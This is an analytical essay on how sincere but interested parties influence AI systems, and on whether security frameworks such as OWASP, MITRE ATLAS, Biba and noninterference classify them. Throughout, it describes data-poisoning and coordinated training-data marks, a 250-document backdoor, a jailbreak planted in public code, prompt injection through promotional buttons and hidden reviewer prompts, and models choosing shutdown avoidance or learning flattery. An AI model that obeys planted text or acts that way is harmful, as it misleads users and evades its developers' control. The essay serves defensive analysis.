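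Salvi and colleagues then looked at what the assistants had written. The assistants praised nearly every sponsored book and rarely made outright false claims. The conversations that ended with a sponsored choice stood out more for how the assistant treated the other books. It added caveats to them or described them in a flat sentence or two, much as the diabetes specialist's guidance treats monitors B and C. The assistants chose their own techniques, so this correlation does not prove that the faint descriptions changed anyone's mind.

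The experiment measured influence more than harm. The researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse than the others on average. Participants could keep their book or take $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups, and Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the assistants had produced genuine conviction. It could equally mean that most participants did not care much which book they got, which would also have made them easy to steer. A clinician choosing a medical device has more reason to resist being steered, but may have less time to check the recommendation.

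The researchers set the objective in these experiments, so the results cannot show what real operators believe. A shop could sincerely believe its own brand suits most customers and tell its assistant to say so. The shop is one of the assistant's principals, unlike a seller who places text where someone else's assistant will read it, so the assistant is doing its job when it promotes the brand.

Commercial pressure on operators is growing, because models are expensive to run and advertising is an obvious way to pay for them. Salvi and colleagues note that major companies that had called advertising in chats "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" have begun experimenting with it. OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, and promised to label them, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. The closest arrangement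 to this in the book experiment, a neutral assistant with sponsored books in front, had little effect. The effects were large only when the promotion was in the answer itself.

### Users who coordinate their data

Users can influence a model too, although one person's data is usually too small a part of the total to matter. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) worked out what a coordinated group could do. Their example is a platform for freelancers that trains a model to tag résumés with skills. Group members agree to add the same harmless, unusual mark to their résumés and, where they can, attach the tag they want. The model learns to associate the mark with the tag, and later applies the tag to any résumé that carries the mark.

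The measure of success, written S(α), is the probability that the trained model gives the desired tag to a randomly chosen résumé once someone adds the mark to it. The group's share of the data is α. A third quantity, ξ, is the share of ordinary résumés that would look like marked ones anyway. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey of how predictions change what they predict, give the result in its simplest form:

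S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α) / α) × ξ

The best possible classifier gives a marked résumé whichever tag is most common among résumés like it in the training data. The group supplies a share α of the data, all of it marked and carrying the desired tag. Everyone else supplies marked résumés amounting to at most (1 − α) × ξ of the data, and in the worst case all of those carry other tags. Dividing that amount by α gives an upper limit on how often the group can fail to get the desired tag.

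Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 freelancers take part, so α is 0.01, and the mark would otherwise appear in one résumé in 10,000, so ξ is 0.0001. Then (0.99 / 0.01) × 0.0001 = 0.0099, and the group succeeds at least 99% of the time. If the mark would otherwise appear in one résumé in 100, the same calculation guarantees success only 1% of the time. A small group therefore needs a mark that hardly anyone else uses.

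This version assumes that the platform's classifier is as good as it could be and that members can change the tags as well as the text. Hardt and colleagues also analysed imperfect classifiers and corrected that analysis in 2024.

They tested the theory on almost 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, training a small language model more than 2,000 times to predict skills. When the group could change both text and tags, it consistently controlled the model's predictions with well under 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 résumés. Real users seldom get to choose their own tags, however. When the group could change only the text, it needed to alter about 10% of the résumés that already had the desired skill (1% to 5% of the whole dataset, depending on the skill). Even then, it could get the skill onto the model's list of predictions but not reliably to the top. Training the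 model for longer increased the group's influence.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect this success to money. If a platform's promotion adds an amount β to what an offering earns, and the mark itself doesn't put customers off, a group can expect to gain at least S(α) × β for each member's offering. The group's members therefore have a financial interest in the outcome, and they may also sincerely think the platform has been treating them unfairly.

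Hardt and colleagues call their approach "decidedly not adversarial" because they see people who coordinate their own data as legitimately pursuing their own interests. They acknowledge that the mathematics is close to that of data poisoning. The label describes only the relationship between the group and the platform. A mark on a résumé doesn't show whether its owner can build a database, so an employer who trusts the mark may hire the wrong person, and a qualified freelancer outside the group may lose the job.

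*Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) later studied two groups acting at once, including on a résumé classifier built on a language model, and *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) extended the theory to more than two. The original theory suggests that groups may interfere with each other, since each has to outweigh the strongest competing signal in the data. All these tests involve classifiers, so they don't show that a few hundred coordinated users could change the advice a large chatbot gives.

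Real campaigns have mostly used simpler methods. ACA Workshop's *About the workshop*, from a research meeting on algorithmic collective action, lists #DeclineNow, in which DoorDash couriers tried to raise their pay by withholding work, and the "No AI Art" posts that artists coordinated on DeviantArt. Both groups stated their motive openly, so there is less to infer than in the Grok cases.

### Writing that becomes training data

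People who write about AI can influence later models without coordinating or even intending to, because developers train models on text from the public web. Even a small share of the training text can have an effect. According to Banerjee and Aarne, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that 250 malicious documents could plant a back door in models of very different sizes. Those documents taught the models one hidden response, which is much easier than changing their general outlook, so the figure does not apply to ordinary articles.

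In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training a model on writing about AI changes how it behaves when told that it is an AI assistant. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), on similar text that differed in what it said about AI. The first model was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

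The researchers then gave each model thousands of dilemmas, each with two possible actions. One action was tempting but wrong, and might, for example, let the AI avoid a shutdown or gain power. About two thirds of the dilemmas resembled situations in the synthetic documents, and the rest came from textbooks that the documents had not drawn on.

| Text about AI in the training data | Wrong choices, dilemmas like those in the synthetic documents | Wrong choices, other dilemmas |
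|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples helped far more than bad examples hurt. Some of the improvement persisted after the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose wrongly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

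In Tice and colleagues' experiment, a model that had read extra stories of misbehaviour made fewer wrong choices than the ordinary model after both had the same further training. That is less alarming than the paper's subtitle, *AI Discourse Causes Self-Fulfilling (Mis)alignment*, might imply. They suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for later training to correct. But when they added such stories only near the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. The experiment therefore gives no simple answer to novelists or safety researchers who worry about giving models bad ideas. It also relied on small models and multiple-choice questions.

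One test by Tice and colleagues needed about 15 million synthetic documents, far more than any one author could write by hand. Some people are nevertheless writing to shape models. Some of Tice and colleagues' other tests used hundreds of thousands of "alignment stories", and they thank a team called Hyperstition for curating them. The aim of shaping models is on record in this case, but there is no record of what the writers expected to gain beyond safer AI.

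Texts about people who use AI can also shape models. AI companies publish reports on fraud and other misuse of their products, usually to warn the public and perhaps also to look responsible. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) asked what a model might learn from such material. They wrote sets of synthetic articles, reports and forum threads about the same 1,625 everyday uses of AI, changing only the users' predominant motive, which was to help others in one set and to exploit them in another.

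A model trained on the exploitative set attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the models trained on the other sets. In a game where players could send money to a partner who might return some, the first model sent 8 cents out of $10 to a person after seeing a record of exploitative behaviour, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

The training documents described users and did not tell the model how to treat them. The researchers also rewrote the documents to remove descriptions of how AI assistants behave, and the changes in belief persisted. Beliefs shifted even when documents describing exploitative users made up only 1% of the training text. But every document in a set had the same message, whereas the real web contains misuse reports alongside accounts of people using AI for homework and recipes. The game results were uneven.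 With no record to go on, both the trusting and the suspicious versions sent more money than the original model, and some patterns changed when Kumar and colleagues repeated the test on another model.

Later training can override what a model learns from documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained a model on documents about a fictional trading company whose AI dispatchers followed a charter of fair rules. The documents totalled about 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Next they trained the model on 8,192 examples of choosing a ship's crew, in which following the charter and maximising profit always led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit over the charter, that rate fell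 to 13%.

In ordinary conversation, the two versions still described and endorsed the charter about equally. An auditor who only asked the second version about its values would have missed the change.

The comparison shows how much more influence a developer's staff can have than outside writers. Someone who prepares the final training examples and sincerely thinks profit is the better guide could undo the effect of a vast library with a couple of hundred examples. Writers probably have more influence on questions that the final training doesn't cover. Few developers are likely to train a model on which of three good glucose monitors to recommend, so a preference from the web could survive. This is an inference, since Baines and colleagues tested rules and motives, not opinions about products.

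### Poisoning as protest

Some people alter their work to damage models trained on it without permission. Nightshade, a tool that researchers at the University of Chicago released in January 2024, changes images so that a model trained on enough of them learns false associations. The researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed images so costly that developers will pay artists for licences instead.

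Artists who use such a tool may be entirely sincere, and they stand to gain if the licences follow. They also work against the system deliberately, so they meet the definition of an adversary as well as that of a sincere but interested party. They use damage to bargain, even if they only want fair payment. The diabetes specialist, by contrast, would be dismayed to learn that her pages had made the hospital's assistant worse.

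*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) describes "data strikes" and coordinated changes to data as ways for users to put pressure on a company. Artists who strike by withholding their pictures give a model less to learn from, but they don't teach it anything false. Artists who poison their pictures instead can mislead people who had no part in the dispute, such as a teacher who asks the finished model for an illustration.

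How much damage protesters do is uncertain. Tramèr (2025), in *Invited talk by Florian Tramèr*, argued that popular collective tools for defending against AI "fail to deliver on their promises". If so, artists who rely on them may be publishing their work with less protection than they think. A single person can sometimes succeed, though. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 later trained on. The text gave users a way past the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne class this as an attack and do not discuss why he did it.

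## Which cases do the frameworks catch, misname or miss?

The framework an assessor uses partly determines whether Pliny's text, the promotional buttons, the edits to Grok and the diabetes specialist's guidance each count as an attack. Comparing the frameworks fairly requires applying the same scoring rule to every case.

### The scoring rule and the verdicts

Each framework gets one of four verdicts on each case:

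- "Wording" means that a definition fits the case as it stands.
- "Adversary" means that the party deliberately did what the framework describes, but the description fits only if someone relabels that party an adversary.
- "Accident" means that the definition fits only if someone treats a deliberate act as unintentional.
- "No" means that nothing in the framework fits.

The verdicts are based on each framework's definitions, not its illustrative scenarios, and use the entry that fits best. They apply to successful attempts and to the party who shaped the system, not a bystander who passed the text along. The table marks a definition "answer only" if it describes a faulty answer but wouldn't help anyone find the source. The verdicts on OWASP use its 2026 definitions of prompt injection and misinformation and its 2025 definition of poisoning. CERT and CISA have separate columns because their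 definitions of an insider threat treat deliberate acts differently.

| Case | OWASP LLM list | MITRE ATLAS | CERT | CISA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's "Summarize with AI" button writes a recommendation into an assistant's memory | Wording (prompt injection) | Adversary | No | No |
| A manufacturer publishes an accurate, persuasive page that mentions the product's main drawback | No | Adversary | No | No |
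| The hospital specialist adds lopsided guidance to the library | Wording, answer only (misinformation) | Adversary | Accident | Wording |
| An employee edits a system prompt out of conviction, without permission | Wording (prompt injection) | Adversary | Accident | Wording |
| A developer trains a model on user approval and it learns to flatter | Wording, answer only (misinformation) | No | No | No |
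| Freelancers plant a shared signal in training data | Wording (poisoning) | Adversary | No | No |
| Authors hide instructions to AI reviewers in their papers | Wording (prompt injection) | Adversary | No | No |
| Writers publish essays about AI, hoping to improve later models | No | Adversary | No | No |
| Control: an outsider hides an instruction in a web page to steal data | Wording (prompt injection) | Wording | No | No |
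| Control: a clerk files an out-of-date dosage table in the library | Wording, answer only (misinformation) | No | Wording | Wording |

### The contested verdicts

Respan describes direct injection as input from a user "or someone with the user's access path". This covers a company that writes the message a promotional button sends when a reader clicks it. The company could object that its request arrived as the user's own message, and that the developer built the memory to store what users ask it to store. But the company used the reader's access path to make that request, and the reader asked only for a summary.

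The product page case differs because developers who connect an assistant to the web want it to take account of what pages say. An accurate page that changes an answer has therefore not made the assistant misbehave. If the page left out the main drawback and the assistant repeated the omission, OWASP's verdict would change to "answer only", because its misinformation category now includes incomplete output, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The manufacturer's motive does not affect either verdict.

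The manufacturer's page closely fits a technique in MITRE's ATLAS called Retrieval Content Crafting, in which adversaries write "content designed to be retrieved by user queries and influence a user". Without the word "adversaries", that description would cover most marketing and much reference writing. MITRE adds that the technique abuses the user's trust, and that the content may get into a database by "abusing the ingestion mechanisms" that admit documents. A manufacturer that simply waits for a search engine to find its page abuses neither the user's trust nor those mechanisms, unless the assessor has already decided that it is an adversary.

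Several OWASP entries come close to covering the specialist's guidance. Prompt injection is doubtful because the hospital wanted staff documents to influence the assistant. Poisoning requires someone to have manipulated data "to introduce" a bias, which poorly describes a doctor writing down what she thinks. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, the entry on the search machinery behind such libraries, seems closer, since Respan notes that many of these weaknesses work even when the retrieved text contains no instructions. But the entry's examples are problems such as one customer's documents appearing in another customer's results, and nothing like that happened at the hospital. The misinformation entry covers an answer that omits price and pump compatibility, but not the pages that caused the omission.

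The employee's edit fits OWASP's general definition of prompt injection but neither the direct nor the indirect kind, because a system prompt isn't user input or outside material. It fits the general definition only if "the developer" means the company. If the developer is whoever can change the prompt, the employee's intention is the developer's, and there is no injection. ATLAS's Modify AI Agent Configuration is a closer match, since it mentions changes to the system prompt, but it describes them as malicious.

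OWASP treats hidden instructions unevenly in its scenarios. It classifies the company's trap in a job description as unintentional injection. In another scenario, it calls an applicant an attacker for splitting instructions across a résumé to get a model's recommendation "despite the actual resume contents". Authors who hide requests for praise in their papers resemble the applicant, and conference organisers who hide prompts to catch lazy reviewers resemble the company. OWASP's definition covers all four cases if the tool's developer did not intend the result.

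Whether the essays count as an attack under ATLAS depends heavily on the word "adversary". Training Data Poisoning covers adding data to "influence the resulting model's behavior", and MITRE says only that the result may be harmful, so even stories that made a model more honest would qualify if their writers were called adversaries. OWASP requires a vulnerability, a back door or a bias, so such stories fall outside its definition, though a critic who disliked the values in them could call those values a bias and include the stories. The freelancers fit OWASP's definition more easily because their mark makes a model give a chosen tag whenever it appears, which is very nearly a back door.

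### Does every framework depend on malice?

ATLAS depends on malice, and in its column seven of the eight cases without a malicious party fit only after relabelling. OWASP's wording covers four of the eight outright and two more through the answer, and none of those six verdicts requires an attacker. CISA's definition does not depend on malice either. CERT's definition covers accidents but is an awkward fit for deliberate, well-meant acts.

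People who know OWASP's work through summaries may still believe the claim. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes goal hijack, an entry in OWASP's separate list for AI agents, as "malicious content" altering an agent's objectives. *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, attributes goal hijack to attackers, and memory and context poisoning to adversaries who plant false knowledge or "bias logic". OWASP's full entries may be broader than either summary.

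### Where the real gaps are

A second claim is that the frameworks mainly miss influence that is deliberate, authorised and free of malice. The cases partly support this. In three of the four cases that OWASP's wording covers outright, someone exceeded their permissions. The company wrote to a memory that belonged to someone else, the employee skipped approval, and the authors gave orders to a reviewer's tool. In the cases that OWASP misses or catches only through the answer, the party usually had permission for the act itself.

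The freelancers are an exception to this pattern. They were editing their own résumés, which the platform presumably allowed, but OWASP's definition of poisoning covers them even so. Some of the "No" answers are also appropriate. Manufacturers and essayists are free to publish accurate work without asking the developer of every model that might read it, and a security framework should not class this as a violation.

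The specialist's guidance is better evidence of a gap because she had permission to add documents but not to set the hospital's policy. It therefore seems right to make a narrower claim, that the frameworks handle a missing permission reasonably well but do badly when someone has permission for an act and not for its effect.

The third claim, that there is another gap when the developer or operator is the interested party, holds up best. Among the cases that involved no malice but had a clearly bad result, OpenAI's training on user approval has the emptiest row. ATLAS's poisoning technique includes manipulating feedback, but ATLAS assumes an adversary and a victim organisation, and OpenAI would have to be both. Insider threats are defined by comparing an employee's conduct with the organisation's interests, so the definitions don't apply when the organisation itself made the decision. OWASP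 covers the answers that endorsed something false or unsupported, but not the flattery itself.

MITRE's External Harms technique includes harm to users and the public, but only when it comes from adversaries who "abuse their access to a victim system". An operator using its own system as planned has not abused its access, so the technique would not cover the bookselling assistant that Salvi and colleagues told to promote certain titles. OWASP's prompt-injection entry would not apply either, because the assistant did what its operator wanted.

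### What a bad fit costs

The most likely harm is that the problem goes unreported, because security assessments often work through a list of categories and produce no finding for a case outside all of them. Respan warns that poor scoping can lead to a clean result "on ground it never covered", and advises assessors to label untested categories as untested instead of counting them as passes. That advice helps with known categories but not with the hospital's problem, which fits none of them.

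A case can also reach the wrong person. If the hospital logs the assistant's preference for monitor A as misinformation, the report will probably go to whoever maintains the model. That person may test for invented facts, find none, and recommend grounding the answers more firmly in the library. Promotional buttons create a related problem. Microsoft (2026) gives security teams a search query that identifies users who clicked such links. The query helps clean up the affected memories, but it returns the names of employees who wanted a summary. An insider-threat team could classify them as people who caused harm unwittingly, but it would have no category for the company that wrote the prompt.

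The frameworks can also lead people to call an ordinary company an attacker. Microsoft coined the term "AI Recommendation Poisoning" and compared the practice to adware, software that forces advertisements on people, and to techniques for gaming search engines. Its main complaint was that the prompts arrive "without clear user awareness or informed consent". That complaint is about permission and would apply whatever the companies believed. Microsoft's definition of memory poisoning also depends on permission, since it refers to an external actor who injects "unauthorized instructions". Microsoft could have used that definition to condemn the buttons without referring to "the attacker's content".

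A company told that its button saves instructions without the reader's agreement can check whether that is true. If it is called an attacker, it can dispute the label instead of its conduct, and is more likely to consult a lawyer. One of the 31 companies was itself a security vendor, which suggests that even people who sell protection against attacks may not recognise this practice as one.

Relabelling may also make the record understate real use. MITRE's July 2026 release labels the memory technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", although Microsoft had counted about 50 real attempts by February. MITRE doesn't explain why in the entry. It may be waiting for proof that an attempt changed someone's recommendations, or it may not count the 31 businesses that made the attempts as adversaries.

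### Databases that start from harm or from expectations

Incident databases avoid some of these difficulties because they record what happened before anyone decides who was responsible. *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists the affected industries, the people affected (consumers and businesses) and the types of harm (reputational and public interest). It has no field for intent, so the monitor could classify the buttons as an incident without deciding whether a blogger who installed one was sincere.

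But a classification based on harm requires evidence that harm occurred, and the entry's evidence is weak. The entry states that "the harm is realized" because Microsoft tracked actual attempts, but Microsoft had not shown that any attempt changed a later recommendation. The entry first calls the harm indirect and then cites a "direct link" between misuse and harm. It also reports more than 50 companies, whereas Microsoft found about 50 prompts from 31 companies. The OECD marks the text as AI-generated and says it does not represent the organisation's official views, so these errors are weak evidence about harm-based classification in general. They do show that when a classification leaves out motive, the argument shifts to whether anyone was actually worse off.

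The monitor also works from published articles. Nobody is likely to write one about a hospital whose assistant prefers a perfectly good glucose monitor.

The AI Risk Repository, which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT first published in 2024, records intent in an unusual sense. It collects risks from existing frameworks and papers, not incidents. It codes a risk as intentional if the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, as unintentional if the outcome was unexpected, and with a third code if the source doesn't specify. No code requires malice, so the repository can record a well-meant but deliberate act without calling it an accident.

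Its code for the specialist would depend on which outcome the assessor had in mind. She expected the assistant to recommend A more often, so that outcome is intentional. If a patient then received a monitor that didn't work with their insulin pump, that outcome would be unintentional, since she presumably didn't expect it. This distinction improves on "malicious or accidental", but it still puts a proud manufacturer and a vandal under the same code whenever each gets the result they expected, and there is no code for who stood to gain. The repository also uses malice as a category elsewhere, since one of its seven subject areas is devoted to malicious actors.

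### Did the choice of cases produce the gaps?

The choice of cases affected the results to some extent. All eight cases involve people who meant no harm, so the proportion of poor verdicts does not measure how often the frameworks fail in a security team's ordinary work. Most of that work concerns fraud, theft and mistakes, and the control cases suggest that the frameworks cope with those. OWASP and ATLAS cover the malicious injection directly. CERT and CISA cover the clerk's error, and OWASP covers the wrong answer that follows from it.

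Several of the "No" verdicts are also correct given the framework's purpose. No one should expect an insider-threat programme to cover a stranger's website, and ATLAS was not designed to catalogue a clerk's mistakes.

The frameworks also handle some of the difficult cases well. OWASP's list has entries for the memory prompt, the hidden instructions to reviewers and the freelancers' signal, and an assessor can apply each without asking what anyone intended. CISA's definition covers the employee's unauthorised edit if it harmed the company. Together, OWASP's list and CISA's definition cover five of the eight cases, counting the specialist's guidance if it led to worse care. Of the other three, the accurate product page and the essays arguably belong outside a security framework.

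Choosing different cases could have made the frameworks look worse. For instance, replacing the essays with the bookselling assistant would have added another row almost as empty as the developer's.

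## Which definitions of a security violation do without intent?

OWASP, ATLAS and the insider-threat guides are all hard to apply to someone who has permission for an act but not for its effect. Computer scientists worked on a version of this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when many people with different rights shared one machine. They defined a violation by who may influence what, regardless of the person's reasons. In 2026, two groups of researchers published similar definitions for AI agents.

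### Integrity levels

Early military rules for computers dealt mainly with secrecy, meaning who may read a document. MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977) proposed rules for who may change one, which became known as the Biba model, after their author. One example in the paper is a database of interstate transport routes. Many people may read it, but very few should be able to alter it, because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency.

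The Biba model divides a computer into subjects, which are programs working for a user, and objects, such as files. Each has an integrity level. An object's level reflects how much damage a bad change to it could do, and a subject's level depends on how far the organisation trusts its user. The strictest version of the model has two main rules:

- a subject may read an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's;
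- a subject may modify an object only if the object's level is no higher than the subject's.

Suppose a program reads file 1 and then writes to file 2. Under the first rule, the program's level can't be higher than file 1's. Under the second, file 2's level can't be higher than the program's. Information can therefore pass from file 1 to file 2 only if file 2's level is the same or lower. The same holds for any longer chain of files and programs, so less trusted material never reaches anything more trusted.

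Motive matters only when someone assigns the levels. MITRE was mainly concerned with "intentionally malicious attack", and it based a person's level on trust that they would not make malicious changes. After that, the rules apply equally to a spy, a careless clerk and an enthusiast who hold the same level.

The diabetes specialist is senior and has permission to write in the hospital's library, so her guidance would probably get a high level and the assistant could read it without breaking a rule. The hospital could instead give a lower level to guidance by anyone a manufacturer pays. The strict rules would then stop the assistant from reading her pages, which would keep out her bias but also deprive clinicians of her expert knowledge of monitor A.

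Two looser versions avoid this. In one, a program may read a less trusted file, but its own level then drops to match. The hospital's assistant could use the specialist's pages but could not update a patient's record afterwards. MITRE found this version awkward because a program can lose access to files it needs and regain it only by restarting. The other version blocks nothing and records the lowest level of information that could have affected each file. A hospital could use such a record to mark an answer as partly based on a paid consultant's guidance.

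None of these versions can be used to judge whether the guidance is balanced. In the Biba model, a system has integrity if it keeps to a set standard of behaviour, whether or not the standard is a good one.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines security by what each user sees. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does changes what the second sees. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) explains why this definition, called noninterference, improved on rules about access. An organisation can follow access rules exactly and still have an obviously insecure system, whereas noninterference concerns what users end up seeing.

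To state the condition formally, let w be a sequence of steps, each consisting of a user and a command. Let out(w, u) be what user u sees after those steps, and let P(w) be the same sequence with every step by group G deleted. Group G does not interfere with group H if, for every possible sequence w and every user u in H:

out(w, u) = out(P(w), u)

The same test works for a set of commands instead of a group of people. In Goguen and Meseguer's example, the commands are those that create, write, modify or delete a file called F. If these commands do not interfere with a user, that user always gets the same answer about F. If F did not exist at the start, the system keeps reporting to that user that it doesn't exist, even after someone else creates it.

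In the hospital, the shortest useful sequence has two steps. The specialist adds her guidance, and then a clinician asks which monitor to choose. Deleting the first step leaves only the question. If the assistant recommends A with the guidance and B without it, the specialist has interfered with the clinician, even though her pages contain no command or false statement. Because a language model's answers can vary by chance, the hospital would have to ask the question many times with and without the guidance and compare how often the assistant recommended A.

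Interference is a violation only if the hospital's policy forbids it, and the hospital connected the library so that staff would influence the answers. Goguen and Meseguer expect an organisation to work out its security needs before expressing them as a formal policy. The hospital has not worked out how far one consultant's pages should determine its recommendations.

Rushby's report describes channel control, a kind of policy that would suit the hospital better. It allows one party to influence another only by an approved route. In Rushby's example, a device encrypts messages for a network. Text may pass from the device's private side to its public side only through the encryption unit, except for address information that the network has to read, which may go through a bypass. The hospital could similarly require guidance from paid consultants to pass through an independent reviewer.

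This policy would detect a consultant who skipped the review, but not a reviewer who approved lopsided guidance, because Rushby treats what the approved components must do as "a separate problem".

### The confused deputy

Permission can also go wrong when a program acts for two parties at once. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare gave its compiler, which turned code into runnable programs, permission to write files in a system directory so that it could record statistics about its own use there. Users could also name a file where the compiler would save debugging information.

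One user gave the name of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the company lost its billing information.

Hardy doesn't say whether the user was malicious, curious or mistaken, and the explanation doesn't depend on the user's intent. The compiler held authority from both the company and the user, and it had no way to specify which authority it was using. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the debugging file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

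Hardy also points out that the debugging code was correct when Tymshare wrote it and became wrong when the company gave the compiler its extra permission. Similarly, guidance that hospital staff wrote years ago for human readers may have been harmless until the hospital connected its library to an assistant that presents the contents as recommendations.

The specialist's case resembles Hardy's in that the assistant gives her opinion the hospital's authority. But the compiler changed a file that the user had no right to change, and Tymshare could have confirmed this from its access rules. The hospital has no rule about who may influence its choice of monitor, so it can't check her influence against one. Capabilities would not help much either, because they can control whether the assistant opens her guidance but not how much weight the model gives the text once it is in context.

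### Deliberate faults without malice

Tymshare gave the compiler its permission on purpose and for a good reason. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* (Landwehr, Bull and colleagues, 1994) includes such decisions in its classification, which it illustrates with 50 real flaws. It first separates intentional flaws from inadvertent ones, then divides the intentional flaws into malicious and non-malicious. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* describes a non-malicious intentional flaw as an unintended but direct result of a design feature.

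*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues including Landwehr, also has a class for deliberate faults without malice. NIST's sample taxonomy of threat sources sorts people into adversarial and accidental, and has no such class.

In the hospital, the description fits the decision to let an assistant answer from whatever staff put in the library. Someone chose that feature deliberately, and the lean towards A follows from it. *A Software Flaw Taxonomy* reports an objection that Landwehr and colleagues should not have listed viruses as flaws, because the flaw is the defect in the system, not the virus. By the same reasoning, the hospital should look for the flaw in its assistant, not in the specialist's pages.

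These classes record how a flaw came about. Before using them, the hospital would need another test to decide whether a lean in a recommendation is a flaw at all.

### Four conditions for a secure action

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) defines security for AI agents by the circumstances of each action. The same instruction to delete a file may be routine tidying if the user gave it and sabotage if it came from a stranger's document, so a filter that checks only the wording can't distinguish the two.

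They call these circumstances the execution context. At each step, it consists of:

- the user's request;
- the agent's actions so far and what came back from them;
- the agent's stored memory;
- the state of outside systems, such as the contents of a shopping basket;
- the authenticated sources, meaning the users and system processes whose identity the system has confirmed;
- a permission graph, which records which source may access or influence which.

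The model reads only the first three. A security check that uses all six also needs several facts that nobody writes down, so Siu and colleagues define five "oracle functions" to supply them. The first extracts the objective from the user's request. The second judges whether the agent's actions so far serve that objective, and the third judges whether the next action does. The fourth identifies which inputs worked as instructions for that next action, and the fifth traces each input to its source. Existing tools only approximate these ideal functions, and determining which input caused a model's action is still an open research problem.

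An action is secure if it meets four conditions. Siu and colleagues illustrate them with an assistant that finds recipes and orders ingredients.

| Condition | What it requires | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The objective is permitted, and the agent's actions as a whole serve it | The agent is ordering ingredients and starts shopping for a frying pan |
| Action alignment | The next action serves the objective | The agent looks up the user's medical records in order to suggest recipes |
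| Source authorisation | Instructions come from authenticated sources | A recipe page tells the agent which of the user's payment cards to use |
| Data isolation | Information goes only where its source may send it | The agent tells one user about another user's grocery budget |

Taken strictly, the third condition would make the assistant useless. If a user asks it to follow a recipe from a website, an instruction to bake the dish at 350°F comes from an unauthenticated source, but obeying it is what the user asked for. Siu and colleagues therefore count an outside instruction as indirect prompt injection only if the resulting action also fails to serve the user's objective. For example, a summarising agent would fail to serve that objective if it obeyed an email telling it to send all customer data to a stranger.

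The payment card example exposes a problem in the formula that combines the conditions. An action passes source authorisation if the source is authenticated or if the action serves the objective. But action alignment already requires every action to serve the objective, so any action that passes action alignment also passes source authorisation. The source condition can therefore never block an action by itself.

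Siu and colleagues say that using the card the page named serves the objective of buying ingredients but is still a violation, because only the user should choose the card. Under their formula, it would be secure unless data isolation happened to prevent it. Their verbal account makes more sense. A user who lets a website decide the oven temperature has not let it decide how to pay, so the source condition needs to specify which decisions the user has handed over.

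### Do the four conditions need an attacker?

The threat model in the same paper describes attackers at length, including their goals, their knowledge and the inputs they can alter, but the four conditions don't mention attackers. No attacker is involved when the assistant shops for a frying pan or reveals a grocery budget. Even indirect prompt injection, as Siu and colleagues define it, requires only an unauthenticated source and an action that doesn't serve the user's objective, so a website owner's honest mistake could meet the definition.

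Memory poisoning is described as the work of an attacker, but the example doesn't depend on malice either. An agent stores a note from a document saying that Alice has temporary administrator rights, and later gives her access to databases she isn't allowed to use. The result would be the same if the document's author had confused Alice with someone else.

*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) mixes the two approaches. It formally defines prompt injection as an "adversarial transformation" of what the model reads, but it also gives a working description that needs no adversary, in which text from a less authoritative source overrides an instruction from a more authoritative one. The specialist's guidance would not count as prompt injection even under the working description. The hospital told its assistant to recommend whatever best suits the patient, and her pages influence how the assistant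 carries out that instruction but do not override it.

Siu and colleagues' framework does better with text that contains no command. They treat any input that caused an action as an instruction, so the specialist's pages would count as instructions if they caused the assistant to choose A. They acknowledge that this treats causation as all-or-nothing, although a passage can influence an answer without fully causing it.

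It is less clear whether her pages come from an authenticated source. The framework treats external files and logged-out users as unauthenticated but the cooking assistant's pantry database as authenticated, and a staff library could reasonably go in either group. The choice has no effect under the published formula, because the result depends only on whether recommending A serves the clinician's objective.

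If A doesn't work with the patient's insulin pump, recommending it fails action alignment, and the framework correctly classifies it as a violation. If A would work but B is just as good and much cheaper, a judge that can answer only yes or no would probably pass the recommendation. The framework then doesn't settle whether favoring A over B is a violation.

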